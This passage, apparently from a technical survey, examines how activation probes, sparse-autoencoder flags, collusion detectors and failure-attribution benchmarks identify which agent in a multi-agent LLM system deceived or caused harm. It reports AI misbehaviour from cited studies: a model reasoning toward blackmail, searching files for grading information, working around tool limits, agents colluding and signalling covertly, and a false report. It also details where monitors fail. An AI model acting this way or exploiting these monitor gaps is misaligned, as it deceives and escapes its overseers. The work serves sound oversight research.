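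Instances that do different work may also need different thresholds. Sadhu and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate in one regulatory domain and then applied them in others. The median false-alarm rate there was 7%, but it was at least 26% in the worst 5% of domain pairs. F1 writes reports, F2 runs commands and M takes notes, so a threshold that suits one may produce many false alarms on another.

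An operator can use a run-level threshold to decide when to call a person, and keep the scores for each instance to show that person where to look. If the crossing is in F1, the person then knows to check F1 rather than the entire run.

### Why a high AUROC doesn't make an alarm valid

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, whereas an alarm depends on a single threshold. Suppose 6 of 100 honest cases score higher than every deceptive case, and the other 94 score lower than every deceptive case. The AUROC is 0.94. But if the operator allows false alarms on only 5% of honest cases, the threshold has to be above every deceptive case's score, so the probe catches no deceptive cases.

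In an audit of four monitoring tasks, Gao defines the unit of an alarm as the task, request or trajectory on which a false alarm uses up reviewers' time. A dataset row may be a poor substitute because one task can produce many rows, each of which could raise an alarm.

| Test | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected at a 5% limit | Detected at a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
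| LASR | Whether the model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The monitors in the first two rows combined activations with features of the text, and those in the last two used activations alone. In AgentDojo, the agent was based on Qwen2.5-7B, and the probe read the agent's activations just after it received a tool result containing a malicious instruction. Gao ran each case ten times and counted the ten attempts as one unit. The AUROC in the table is calculated over individual attempts, but the detection rates are for whole cases. The probe that averaged activations caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instruction at least once, at the 5% limit.

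A last-token probe caught 20 of the 38 at the 10% limit, but it raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases that contained a safe attempt (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of that many false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the threshold evidently no longer fit the cases. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent honest cases for calibration, too few for either limit, so Gao set no threshold. A dashboard might have displayed the resulting lack of alarms as a false-alarm rate of zero.

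The size of the unit also changed the results. With one attempt per AgentDojo case, a monitor that read only text caught 5 of 14 dangerous cases at the 5% limit. With ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38. The two sets of cases differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it shows why an operator can't assume that a threshold set on single agents will suit a run with many.

A probe with a lower AUROC can make a better alarm. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a probe for low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm limit it caught 81.1% of refusals, up from 77.8%, and raised fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% limit failed.

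Gao's rule for cases with mixed outcomes is particularly useful for attribution. In 31 AgentDojo cases, some attempts obeyed the malicious instruction and others didn't. If the monitor flagged a safe attempt, Gao counted a false alarm, even if another attempt at the same case was unsafe. In the running example, this rule would count an alarm on an innocent F2 as an error even if F1 was lying, whereas a test that scored only whole runs would count it as a success.

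Gao proposes that developers specify eight things before they call a score a valid alarm: what it predicts, what information is available, which cases are independent, when the monitor reads the score, what unit an alarm covers, what it must outperform, how the threshold was set, and how harmful mistakes are. None of the four monitors met the full standard. Activations still improved detection. At the 5% limit, adding them to a text-based monitor raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2% on Models Under Pressure and from 61.3% to 71.9% on LASR. The evidence from agents is more limited because it comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo supplied two fewer dangerous cases than Gao had planned for.

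### Flags on whole training transcripts

Developers can also use internal signals to choose which transcripts to read. Anthropic did this during training, according to its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Researchers can often match a feature to a concept. Anthropic picked out features for deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), among others.

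The company then sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if that maximum was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning remaining groups.

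This process found some behaviour worth investigating. In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be graded, and it eventually found that information. In another, features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active while the model worked around the limits of its tools to run shell commands. In a third, the model had to delete files but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active as it considered this. Emptying the files was a valid solution, so the flag justified examining the episode but did not prove wrongdoing.

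The threshold is suited to finding transcripts to review. By design, about 1% of ordinary transcripts exceed it for any one feature. With 20 independent features, about 18% would exceed it for at least one. Long transcripts would also exceed it more often than short ones, because the maximum is taken over more tokens.

A flag on a whole transcript doesn't identify who wrote the text that triggered it. P's transcript can contain the engineer's messages, the spy novel, F1's report and P's own replies, and the highest activation could occur on any of them. Anthropic's filter, which excludes text the model was only reading, makes sense when the aim is to find the model's own misbehaviour in training. With several agents, it could remove the most useful evidence. In the earlier example, the probe fired only when M read F1's report, so such a filter might discard M's flag, the only alarm about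 F1's lie. If the monitor saves the position of the highest activation and whether the model generated that token, the overseer can instead use M's flag to start finding out who wrote the sentence.

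## Signals that pass from one agent to another

A monitor can trace an activation to the right request and still implicate the wrong agent. For example, the probe fired on M while M was only reading F1's false report. A model that reads a deceptive message may represent the deception without intending to deceive anyone. The overseer therefore needs to know whether a signal is about the agent that computed it or about another agent whose message that agent was reading.

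### What deception probes learn

Standard training data do little to train a probe to distinguish a model that is lying from one that is reading someone else's lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a common recipe in which a model processes the same statement twice, first under instructions to pretend to be an honest person and then under instructions to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement is identical in both cases, the probe can't use its wording to tell them apart, and the paper concludes that its probes detect intent rather than content. But these pairs include no examples of the model reading someone else's lie, so the probe isn't trained to give such examples a low score.

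*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers what would have to be true inside a model for such a probe to work. The easiest case would be if the model had a feature that must activate whenever the model deceives. For attribution, the feature must also stay inactive when the model reads about deception by others.

Activations can carry information about an agent's own plans. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) compared promises to cooperate that deceptive agents had planned to break with promises that were broken only because the game reversed an agent's choice to cooperate. A classifier that read activations at the moment of decision distinguished the two with an AUROC of 1.00, while one that read the messages reached only 0.65. However, only 25 of the 1,261 promises were in the second group, and a classifier that read fields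 from the prompt reached 0.76, so the prompts also contained some information about the difference. The test also provides little evidence about agents that receive messages, because the classifier read the activations of the agent that made the decision.

### Whose state a representation describes

The most detailed evidence on how a model separates speakers concerns emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction representing each of 171 emotions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used dialogues in which the human and the AI assistant had different, randomly chosen emotions. They fitted separate probes for each character's emotion on the human's turns and on the assistant's turns.

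The probe for the human's emotion during the human's turn was very similar to the probe for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn. The two probes for the listener's emotion also resembled each other. But the speaker probes were nearly orthogonal to the listener probes, so a score on one gives almost no information about a score on the other. The pattern was the same when the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with generic characters.

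So the model separates the present speaker from the other speaker, but it has no special direction for itself. While M processes F1's report, the present speaker is F1, so a present-speaker probe on M's activations would measure M's representation of F1. We don't know whether models represent deception in the same way.

In one of the paper's examples, a test of an early version of Sonnet 4.5, the assistant read company emails and learned that an executive who was about to restrict it was having an affair. The score for a desperation direction in the model's activations rose sharply while the assistant read the executive's plea for secrecy, and was high again while the assistant reasoned its way to blackmail. An overseer who saw only the score could easily confuse the executive's desperation with the assistant's. The assistant's desperation is clearly worth detecting, because adding more of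 this direction to the activations made blackmail more frequent.

The position of the signal helps to separate them. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion scores at the end of the user's message with scores at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply begins. Across eight conversations, scores at the two positions were almost unrelated (correlation 0.11). Scores at the colon predicted the emotion of the reply better (0.87) than scores at the end of the user's message (0.59). An overseer who wants to know about M should therefore look at the start of M's own turn as well as at the peak inside F1's report.

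An overseer shouldn't expect a steady signal that marks F1 as deceptive throughout its work. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a probe for emotions that a character feels but isn't currently expressing. Their probe identified hidden emotions in held-out dialogues 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance. On ordinary documents, however, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data.

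Some models mark their own messages. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 models for a "self-index", a representation that separates a model's own messages from those of the user and the system, and found none in 12 of them. In models that have one, copying it into a user's message made the model claim that message as its own.

Even where a self-index exists, it would be a poor guide to which instance wrote a text. F1's copied history contains P's replies as assistant messages, so the index would presumably mark P's words as F1's own. When F1's report returns to P as tool output, the index would presumably mark it as someone else's, although the same weights produced it.

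### Detecting compromised agents

If reading a message changes an agent's activations, a malicious message might leave a trace in every agent it reaches. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) claims that the activations of compromised agents cluster, so that two compromised agents are closer to each other than to an unaffected one, and that the malicious pattern spreads through messages. In the paper's formula for this spread, a recipient's next activation depends on the message it received. That is also true of harmless messages, so the formula doesn't show that anything malicious has spread. The paper reports how well its detector works, but not the distances between agents' activations.

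The detector takes the final layer's activation at the last token of an agent's response, h, and scales it to length 1. It compares the result with μ, the average of the scaled activations from normal runs:

δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

If δ is above 0.12, the detector flags the agent. It scores each agent separately, so it uses neither the clustering nor the spread.

Xu and colleagues tested the detector against misleading text in prompts, manipulated tool outputs and false memories. The systems had 8 to 80 agents, built on four open models, and the attacks compromised up to 40% of the agents. In the main comparison, which used GPT-OSS-20B, the detector caught 92% to 95% of compromised agents and flagged 4% to 7% of normal ones. G-Safeguard, which analyses the graph of messages between agents, caught 78% to 82% when agents worked in fixed rounds, but only 49% to 55% when they worked at their own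 pace, as forks do. The detector that Xu and colleagues tested performed almost equally well in both settings.

The detector also depends on knowing what normal work looks like. Xu and colleagues started with 100 normal examples from a test of common-sense questions, moved the detector to two other tasks, and gradually added normal examples from the new task:

| Examples added from the new task | False alarms, tool-attack task | False alarms, memory-attack task |
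|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

At first the detector flagged every normal agent. Discarding the old examples helps, and the paper estimates that 50 to 100 new ones are then enough. An operator whose agents change jobs every hour would have trouble collecting enough new examples in time.

None of these tests separates the source of an attack from the agents it influenced. Suppose F1 is compromised and P merely believes its report. If the pattern spreads as the paper claims, the detector could flag both. The paper doesn't say whether its labels would count P as compromised. If P counts as compromised, a flag can't identify the source. If P doesn't, the low false-alarm rate suggests that F1's message barely changes P's activations, which is good for attribution but counts against the claim about spread.

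Another doubt is that the detector may partly be recognising a difference in the agents' prompts. In the paper's example of a memory attack, the attacked agent is instructed to convince other agents of its answer, while a normal agent is instructed to work out the answer with them.

Xu and colleagues' system corrects a flagged agent instead of shutting it down. It pushes the agent's activation towards μ and generates the response again, which makes that response take about 12% longer. On a task that needed five specialised agents, the system finished 96% of jobs this way, compared with 68% when G-Safeguard removed the agents it suspected. Correcting an innocent reader would probably do less damage than removing it, but the source would remain active.

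### Collusion as a relation between agents

Monitors that examine each agent separately can miss harm divided among several agents. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, therefore combine internal signals from a group of agents. Their benchmark, NARCBench, has 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. The researchers ran each scenario once with honest agents and once with two agents that had secretly agreed to push the worse option. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides who will receive a liver, and the colluders favour the patient preferred by a major donor. They kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as agreed and their messages showed coordination.

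They trained a linear probe to separate colluders from honest agents, using activations at the last token of each agent's public messages. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction d, and agent j's score is s[j] = z[j] · d, where z[j] is its standardised activation. With the scores sorted from highest (s₁) to lowest (s₄), the paper combines the agents in five ways:

- Peak Suspicion is the highest score, s₁.
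- Deception Split is the gap between the top and bottom pairs, (s₁ + s₂)/2 − (s₃ + s₄)/2.
- The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the variance, range and mean of the scores, together with Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation joins the four activation vectors in order of score, compresses them to 50 numbers and gives them to a classifier.
- Activation Alignment is the average cosine similarity between the activations of each pair of agents. It doesn't use d.

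Suppose four agents score 2.1, 1.9, 0.3 and 0.1, so Peak Suspicion is 2.1 and Deception Split is 1.8. If all four inherit the page from the spy novel and it adds 1.5 to every score, Peak Suspicion rises to 3.6 but Deception Split stays at 1.8. This makes Deception Split useful for forks, but it doesn't help when only some agents have read the suspicious text. For example, if P and M have read F1's report and F2 hasn't, the high scores may belong to F1, P and M.

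Rose and colleagues then tested the methods without further training on six new kinds of task, such as code review and stock analysis, and on a card game. In the game, one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code the two invented beforehand. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across four open models:

| Method | New kinds of task | Card game |
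|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.56 to 0.90 | 0.74 to 1.00 |
| Deception Split | 0.65 to 0.92 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.64 to 0.93 | 0.65 to 1.00 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.62 to 0.89 | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48 to 0.73 | 0.76 to 1.00 |

The best method for each model reached at least 0.99 on the card game. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and a few examples, caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs, so activations clearly helped there. The new tasks were harder. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught 38% of collusion runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and that rate is uncertain because the test had only 36 honest runs. With eight agents instead of four, two of them colluding, the card game remained easy, but the AUROC on the new tasks was between 0.45 and 0.64 on Qwen3-32B.

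A larger problem is that the colluders' system prompts told them to collude. Every agent received the same final user prompt, but the activations could still reflect the system prompt, so the probe may detect that an agent has read such an instruction. As a check, the researchers trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. That rules out some accidental differences, but it doesn't test the effect of the instruction, because neither half had been told to collude.

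Rose and colleagues also tried a setting without such instructions. Two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a bug stopped them from sending enough of it to check. The researchers counted at least one agent as colluding in 229 of 480 rounds, though they acknowledge that some of these cases may have been bad judgement instead. The three methods that rely only on the scores did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.51. Activation Alignment reached 0.64 and Sorted Concatenation 0.73.

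The signal can also be very weak in a small model. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on 200 prompts from the committee scenarios had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.66, which fell to between 0.55 and 0.63 on scenarios the probe had not seen. A simple classifier using only the words of the instructions separated the two groups clearly. The labels recorded what each agent had been told to do, and some agents may not have done it.

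NARCBench measures whether a run contains collusion, not which agents took part. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and 20 can form over a million. Deception Split singles out the two highest scorers, but the benchmark doesn't score whether they are the right pair.

An alarm for collusion should name the suspected group and include the messages that connect its members, even if somebody later has to decide who was responsible for a failed task. Naming only one agent may be the wrong aim. In the stock analysis task, one colluder praises a chosen share and the other criticises the alternatives. Each argument is defensible alone, and the manipulation lies in the agents' coordination. If an overseer stopped only the agent with the higher score, the other would be free to find a new partner.

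Since a single reading is often inconclusive, Rose and colleagues propose adding up evidence over time, though they haven't yet tested this. The monitor converts each reading into a factor E[t] that averages at most 1 in honest runs, whatever came before, and multiplies the factors:

W[t] = E[t] · W[t−1], starting from W[0] = 1

To limit false alarms to 1% of honest runs, the monitor raises an alarm when W reaches 100. Three readings that each multiply W by 5 bring it to 125 and trigger the alarm. But if those readings come from F1, P and M processing the same sentence, the monitor has counted one piece of evidence three times, and the 1% limit no longer holds.

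### Tests that separate reading from writing

The simplest test is to score only the tokens an agent generated. Undercurrent's row map already labels them, so the test takes almost no extra work. It would show that M was reading when the probe fired. But a generated token can still carry another agent's signal, because M may quote F1 or be affected by what it has just read. Sofroniew and colleagues gave their model two prompts that differed in one word, which described a marriage as going through a hard or a good time. The sentences that followed were identical, but the model's happiness scores on them still differed in the later layers.

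An overseer can also compare times. If F1's score rose before M read the report, F1 is the more likely source. This comparison requires the order of the messages and the saved scores as well as the flags. F1's own tokens scored just below the threshold, so from the flags alone M would appear to come first. But an earlier score doesn't prove that F1 influenced M, since both inherited P's history and may have reacted to the same malicious instruction.

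In a third test, the overseer replays M's prompt with the report attributed to M or to the engineer instead of F1, and changes nothing else. If the score on "intact" hardly changes, the probe isn't sensitive to the stated author, and the overseer can't tell from its flags whose deception it detected. That result wouldn't be surprising, given how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions.

The most informative test removes a message and measures the change in score. Let x be M's prompt, m a message in it, and y the notes that M wrote. S(y | x) is the probe's average score on those notes when the model processes them after x. The effect of the message is

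Δ(m) = S(y | x) − S(y | x without m).

Here are some invented results:

| Text scored | Message removed | Score before | Score after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's notes | F1's report | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| M's notes | An unrelated message of the same length | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| F1's report | P's instructions to F1 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

F1's report accounts for most of M's high score, while P's instructions account for little of F1's. The signal therefore probably began with F1, unless something earlier in the shared history caused it. The overseer can test that by removing the malicious instruction at token 40,000.

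Removing a message can mislead the overseer. M wrote in its notes that the backups are intact. If the overseer removes F1's report, M appears to have made this up, and the score may rise instead of falling. To avoid this, the overseer can replace the report with a neutral message of the same length, or let M write new notes several times, since its output varies. If F2 also reported that the backups were intact, removing either report alone might change nothing, so the overseer has to remove both. Testing every combination of ten messages would take 1,024 runs.

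A change in score also doesn't show that behaviour changed. Rose and colleagues' strict definition of collusion requires that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without some message from the others. They use a weaker definition in practice because a monitor can't always rerun events. For F2, a rerun would need a sandbox with a copy of the backups.

The cost of a replay depends mainly on how early the change occurs. Suppose M's instructions and notes total 460 tokens and the server still has the rest of the conversation in its cache. The estimates below use the earlier Claude Opus prices as a rough guide, although the operator would need a model whose activations it can read.

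| Test | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Score only generated tokens | Almost none |
| Compare times | Four bytes per token for saved scores, and a log of messages |
| Change the named author of F1's report | About 5 cents per replay |
| Remove F1's report | About 5 cents per replay |
| Remove the instruction at token 40,000 | About 31 cents per replay |
| Let M rewrite its notes ten times | About ten times the cost of one replay, plus the new text |

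Operators can reduce the need for these tests by checking the probe before they use it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) trained a probe on activations from models that were judging whether a response was deceptive, then applied it to activations from the same models while they generated responses. An operator could adapt this design by scoring a set of false reports twice, once as the model writes them and once as another instance reads them. If the two sets of scores largely overlap, a high score from that probe is a reason to look for the author of the text, not to stop the agent whose activations were scored.

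## From the flagged agent to the agent at fault

An overseer who has found the author of a suspicious passage may still not know which agent caused the harm. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that made a run fail. A step is one action by one agent, such as a message or a tool call. Researchers developed failure attribution for debugging, so most methods start from a failed task and its log rather than from a probe's flag.

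### Competing definitions of fault

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several such mistakes, they blame the earliest:

(i*, t*) = the earliest (i, t) for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0

Here τ is the run, i is the agent that acted at step t, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

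Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. A mistake doesn't count if another agent can still correct it. They also consider each agent's role, so if one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it, they blame the verifier, whose job was to catch it.

A prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives the judging model a third rule, which is to prefer the first step where an agent introduced the error despite having enough information to act correctly.

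These definitions can identify different agents. Suppose that, in the running example, the engineer told P early in the day to keep the backups, but P didn't repeat the instruction when it told F2 to free some disk space. After F2 deletes the backups, the company has one hour to restore them. F1's job includes checking the backup folder, but it gives a false report, so nobody restores them in time. As before, the probe fires on M while M reads that report.

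| Question | Agent |
|---|---|
| Whose activations raised the flag? | M |
| Who deleted the backups? | F2 |
| Who made the earliest mistake that a correction would have fixed? | P |
| Who first had enough information but introduced the error? | F2 |
| Whose job was it to catch the error while the company could still recover? | F1 |

The fourth answer depends on F2 being a fork. An ordinary subagent would have seen only P's instructions, not the engineer's warning, so the blame would shift to P. The last answer depends on how strictly the overseer applies Chen and colleagues' definition. P could still have checked the folder itself after reading F1's report, so strictly speaking, failure became inevitable only when the hour ran out.

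### The first benchmark

In May 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues released Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. All but one of the systems were teams that an algorithm had assembled for a particular question. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator that directs specialists such as a web browser agent. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations.

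The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the culprits in three ways. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the task:

| Method | What the judging model does | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | Reads the whole log and names an agent and a step | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | Reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds | 32.1% | 14.2% |
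| Binary search | Chooses the half of the log with the mistake, then repeats | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | – | 20.6% | 11.6% |

All-at-once had enough context to compare agents, but it did worse than guessing at finding the exact step in a long log. Step-by-step focused on one action at a time, but it often gave an answer before reading what happened next. Binary search fell between the two on both measures. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never identified the correct step.

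### What fuller traces add

Who&When records what agents wrote but not the full prompts they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems, with each agent's complete input and configuration and an environment for rerunning the system.

Of the methods tested without replay, the best used an agent that could search the trace. It named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With outputs alone, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered them nearly as much, to 56% and 19%. In the running example, F2's input shows that F2 had seen the engineer's warning, so a log with only F2's messages and commands would make P look solely responsible.

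Early mistakes were harder to find in Magentic-One. Accuracy in identifying the faulty step was 8% when the failure began in the first third of the run and 52% when it began in the last third. An early planning error may have no visible effect until much later, as with P's incomplete instructions.

### The best current scores

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports the highest recent step scores on the full Who&When dataset. Its method starts from the final result and works backward through hand-offs between agents and through distinctive numbers, names and phrases that recur across steps. It gives the judging model details of the steps found this way and a brief overview of the rest.

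| Benchmark | Judging model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| LongRCA, 156 steps on average | GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Although the judging model had the correct answers on Who&When but not on LongRCA, the drop suggests that long runs remain difficult, and the engineer's day of work would be a long run. A stronger judge doesn't solve the problem. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the decisive step in 45.2% of failures, and the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 missed about half.

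Some high scores on other benchmarks are weak evidence of skill at attribution. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in its tests. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable. No step had made failure inevitable, so the label marked where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. A score is therefore more useful when reported with the score of the best rule that ignores the log's contents.

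### What the judging model's activations contain

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a judging model's activations reveal more than its answer does. These activations come from a model reading the log afterwards, not from the agents that did the work.

The researchers gave Who&When transcripts to seven small models and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of each step. The probe scored every step, and the step with the highest score was its answer. On the shorter transcripts, Qwen 7B named the right step 14.3% of the time with the best prompt, and a probe on its activations did so 47.6% of the time.

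They also looked for the attention heads involved, which are parallel units within an attention layer. "Locator" heads put most of their attention on the failing step, and "writer" heads strongly influence the step number in the answer. The researchers chose a step by a vote across the locator heads, then added that step's direction to the writer heads' outputs. This intervention, called grafting, raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on the shorter transcripts, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on the longer ones.

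Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models' internals contain more information about the failures than their answers do. The grafting results support this, but the comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on labelled failures from the same benchmark, while the prompted model was not. The probes also didn't beat prompting a much stronger model. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52.4% on the shorter transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39.3% on the longer ones, where the best probe reached 28.6%.

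The failing agent's own activations may be more useful for noticing a failure than for locating it. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far each activation was from those in successful runs. The largest distance in a run separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for a similar measure based on text. But on failures where the agent gave up, choosing the step with the largest distance did no better than always choosing the last step.

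### Attribution when only some stages are visible

An operator may not be able to record every output, or may not want to pay for it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, borrow a method that factories use to trace defects through a production line. They divide a run into stages and model how deviations pass from one to the next:

x[k] = A · x[k−1] + B · u[k] + H · z[k] + noise

y[k] = C · x[k] + noise

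At stage k, u is the information the stage receives, x is a hidden state that carries earlier deviations forward, z is a new disturbance, and y is a measurement of the stage's output. The matrices A, B, H and C determine how strongly these quantities affect one another. The researchers fit the model to normal runs with z set to zero. After a failure, they look for the disturbance whose later effects best match the observed deviations. They could then trace a large deviation in F1's output to F2 if F2's output had already deviated in a way that explains it.

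AgentSoV identified the right step in 39.3% of Magentic-One failures, against 31.5% for the best GPT-5.5 prompt. It kept this accuracy with 10% of the stages observed, but needed a much larger share on BFCL, a set of tool-calling tasks. Hiding the web browser agent's output hurt results most on Magentic-One, while hiding either of two agents on a third benchmark improved them.

This is encouraging for operators with limited logs, but even with no loss of accuracy on Magentic-One, the model is still wrong about the step in six cases out of ten, and that test had only 54 failures. The model also needs normal runs with a comparable structure, and a harness that starts different forks for every job may not produce them.

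### Counterfactual replay

Counterfactual replay tests whether an agent is at fault by changing one step, running the system again and comparing the outcomes. It measures whether the task succeeds, while the message-removal tests described earlier measure the change in a probe's score.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used replay to score 13 models on 62 failures in a simulated online shop. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, executed the new action, and let the original agent continue on its own. They did this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action as a control:

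causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The control matters because agents behave differently from run to run. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% succeeded. Grok 4.7 had the highest score. Its corrections led to success 55.8% of the time, 51.3 percentage points above the control. However, none of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

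A single pair of runs is weak evidence, as *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) also cautions. If a change has no effect and the agent succeeds 27.7% of the time either way, one pair will still show a false repair 20% of the time. Even with five runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 32 points.

Repeating the replays gets expensive. The failures in the simulated shop averaged 66 steps, so testing every step with five continuations and five controls would take 660 partial runs, about as much work as 330 complete ones. At $9.70 per complete run, the average cost of a coding session in Zhu and colleagues' logs, testing one failure would cost about $3,200. It makes more sense to let a judging model choose a few candidate steps and replay only those. When Chen and colleagues did this, accuracy at identifying the step at fault rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

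Replay can also repeat the harm. An agent that continues from an earlier step may send real emails or delete real files, so the overseer needs a sandbox. Canale and Soulis's shop was deterministic, and they checked that every recorded observation recurred exactly before they changed anything. Exact replay would be difficult for the engineer's job, where P, F1 and F2 work at the same time. The overseer would have to restore the files and all the agents' conversations to the moment before F2's deletion, then run the agents with similar timing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming in their formal definition that only one agent acts at a time, as do Chen and colleagues.

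*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a test that uses less compute. It changes the context of one decision and samples the model's next action without continuing the run. An overseer could add the engineer's warning to P's instructions and count how often F2 still chooses to delete the backups. The test has no side effects if nobody executes the commands, but it can't show whether the whole job would have succeeded.

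### When more than one agent is responsible

Fixing a failed run by correcting one step doesn't show that the failure began at that step. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can make the run succeed. Likewise, the company would have kept its backups if P had repeated the warning, if F2 had left the folder alone, or if F1 had reported the loss.

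The opposite problem arises when two actions are each enough to cause the failure. Suppose that P had also scheduled a clean-up script that would have deleted the backups a minute after F2 did, and that nobody could restore them. As with the message-removal tests, changing one thing at a time would then clear both agents.

| Correction | F2's deletion and F1's false report, both needed for the loss | F2's deletion and P's script, each enough for the loss |
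|---|---|---|
| None | Backups lost | Backups lost |
| F2 only | Saved | Lost |
| The other agent only | Saved | Lost |
| Both | Saved | Saved |

F2 would still be at fault in the second case under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' definition, because they assume that later actions are also corrected. In an actual replay, P's script would run as before and the backups would be lost.

Canale and Soulis mention another approach, which divides the responsibility between agents using Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount its correction adds across every possible order of corrections. Whichever correction comes first saves the backups in the first case, and whichever comes last saves them in the second, so each agent gets half the credit in both. Because the shares don't distinguish the two cases, the overseer should keep the four outcomes as well.

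Failures with several causes may be common. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 failures in the simulated shop, perhaps because those failures combined several independent mistakes. According to *DeFA* (2026), some cases in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, have more than one acceptable answer.

A benchmark that allows for several faulty agents also has to penalise naming agents that were not at fault. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that naming every agent scored 49.2% on one benchmark's partial-credit measure, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, naming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. AgentSoV, which can estimate several disturbances at once, identified the exact set in 46.8% of cases on a version of the same benchmark, compared with 16.5% for the best GPT-5.5 prompt.

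### From honest mistakes to misconduct

Nearly all of this evidence concerns agents that were trying to do their jobs, but part of it should carry over to deception and sabotage. Replay doesn't depend on motive. If the backups survive whenever F2 leaves the folder alone, F2's deletion mattered, whether it was careless or deliberate. Complete inputs should also help, because they show what each agent had been told.

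However, most attribution methods start from a failed task, and an agent can also misbehave during a successful one. If F2 freed the disk space but also secretly copied customer data elsewhere, the task would count as a success and nobody would look for an agent at fault. To use these methods, the overseer would first have to define the data leak as the failure.

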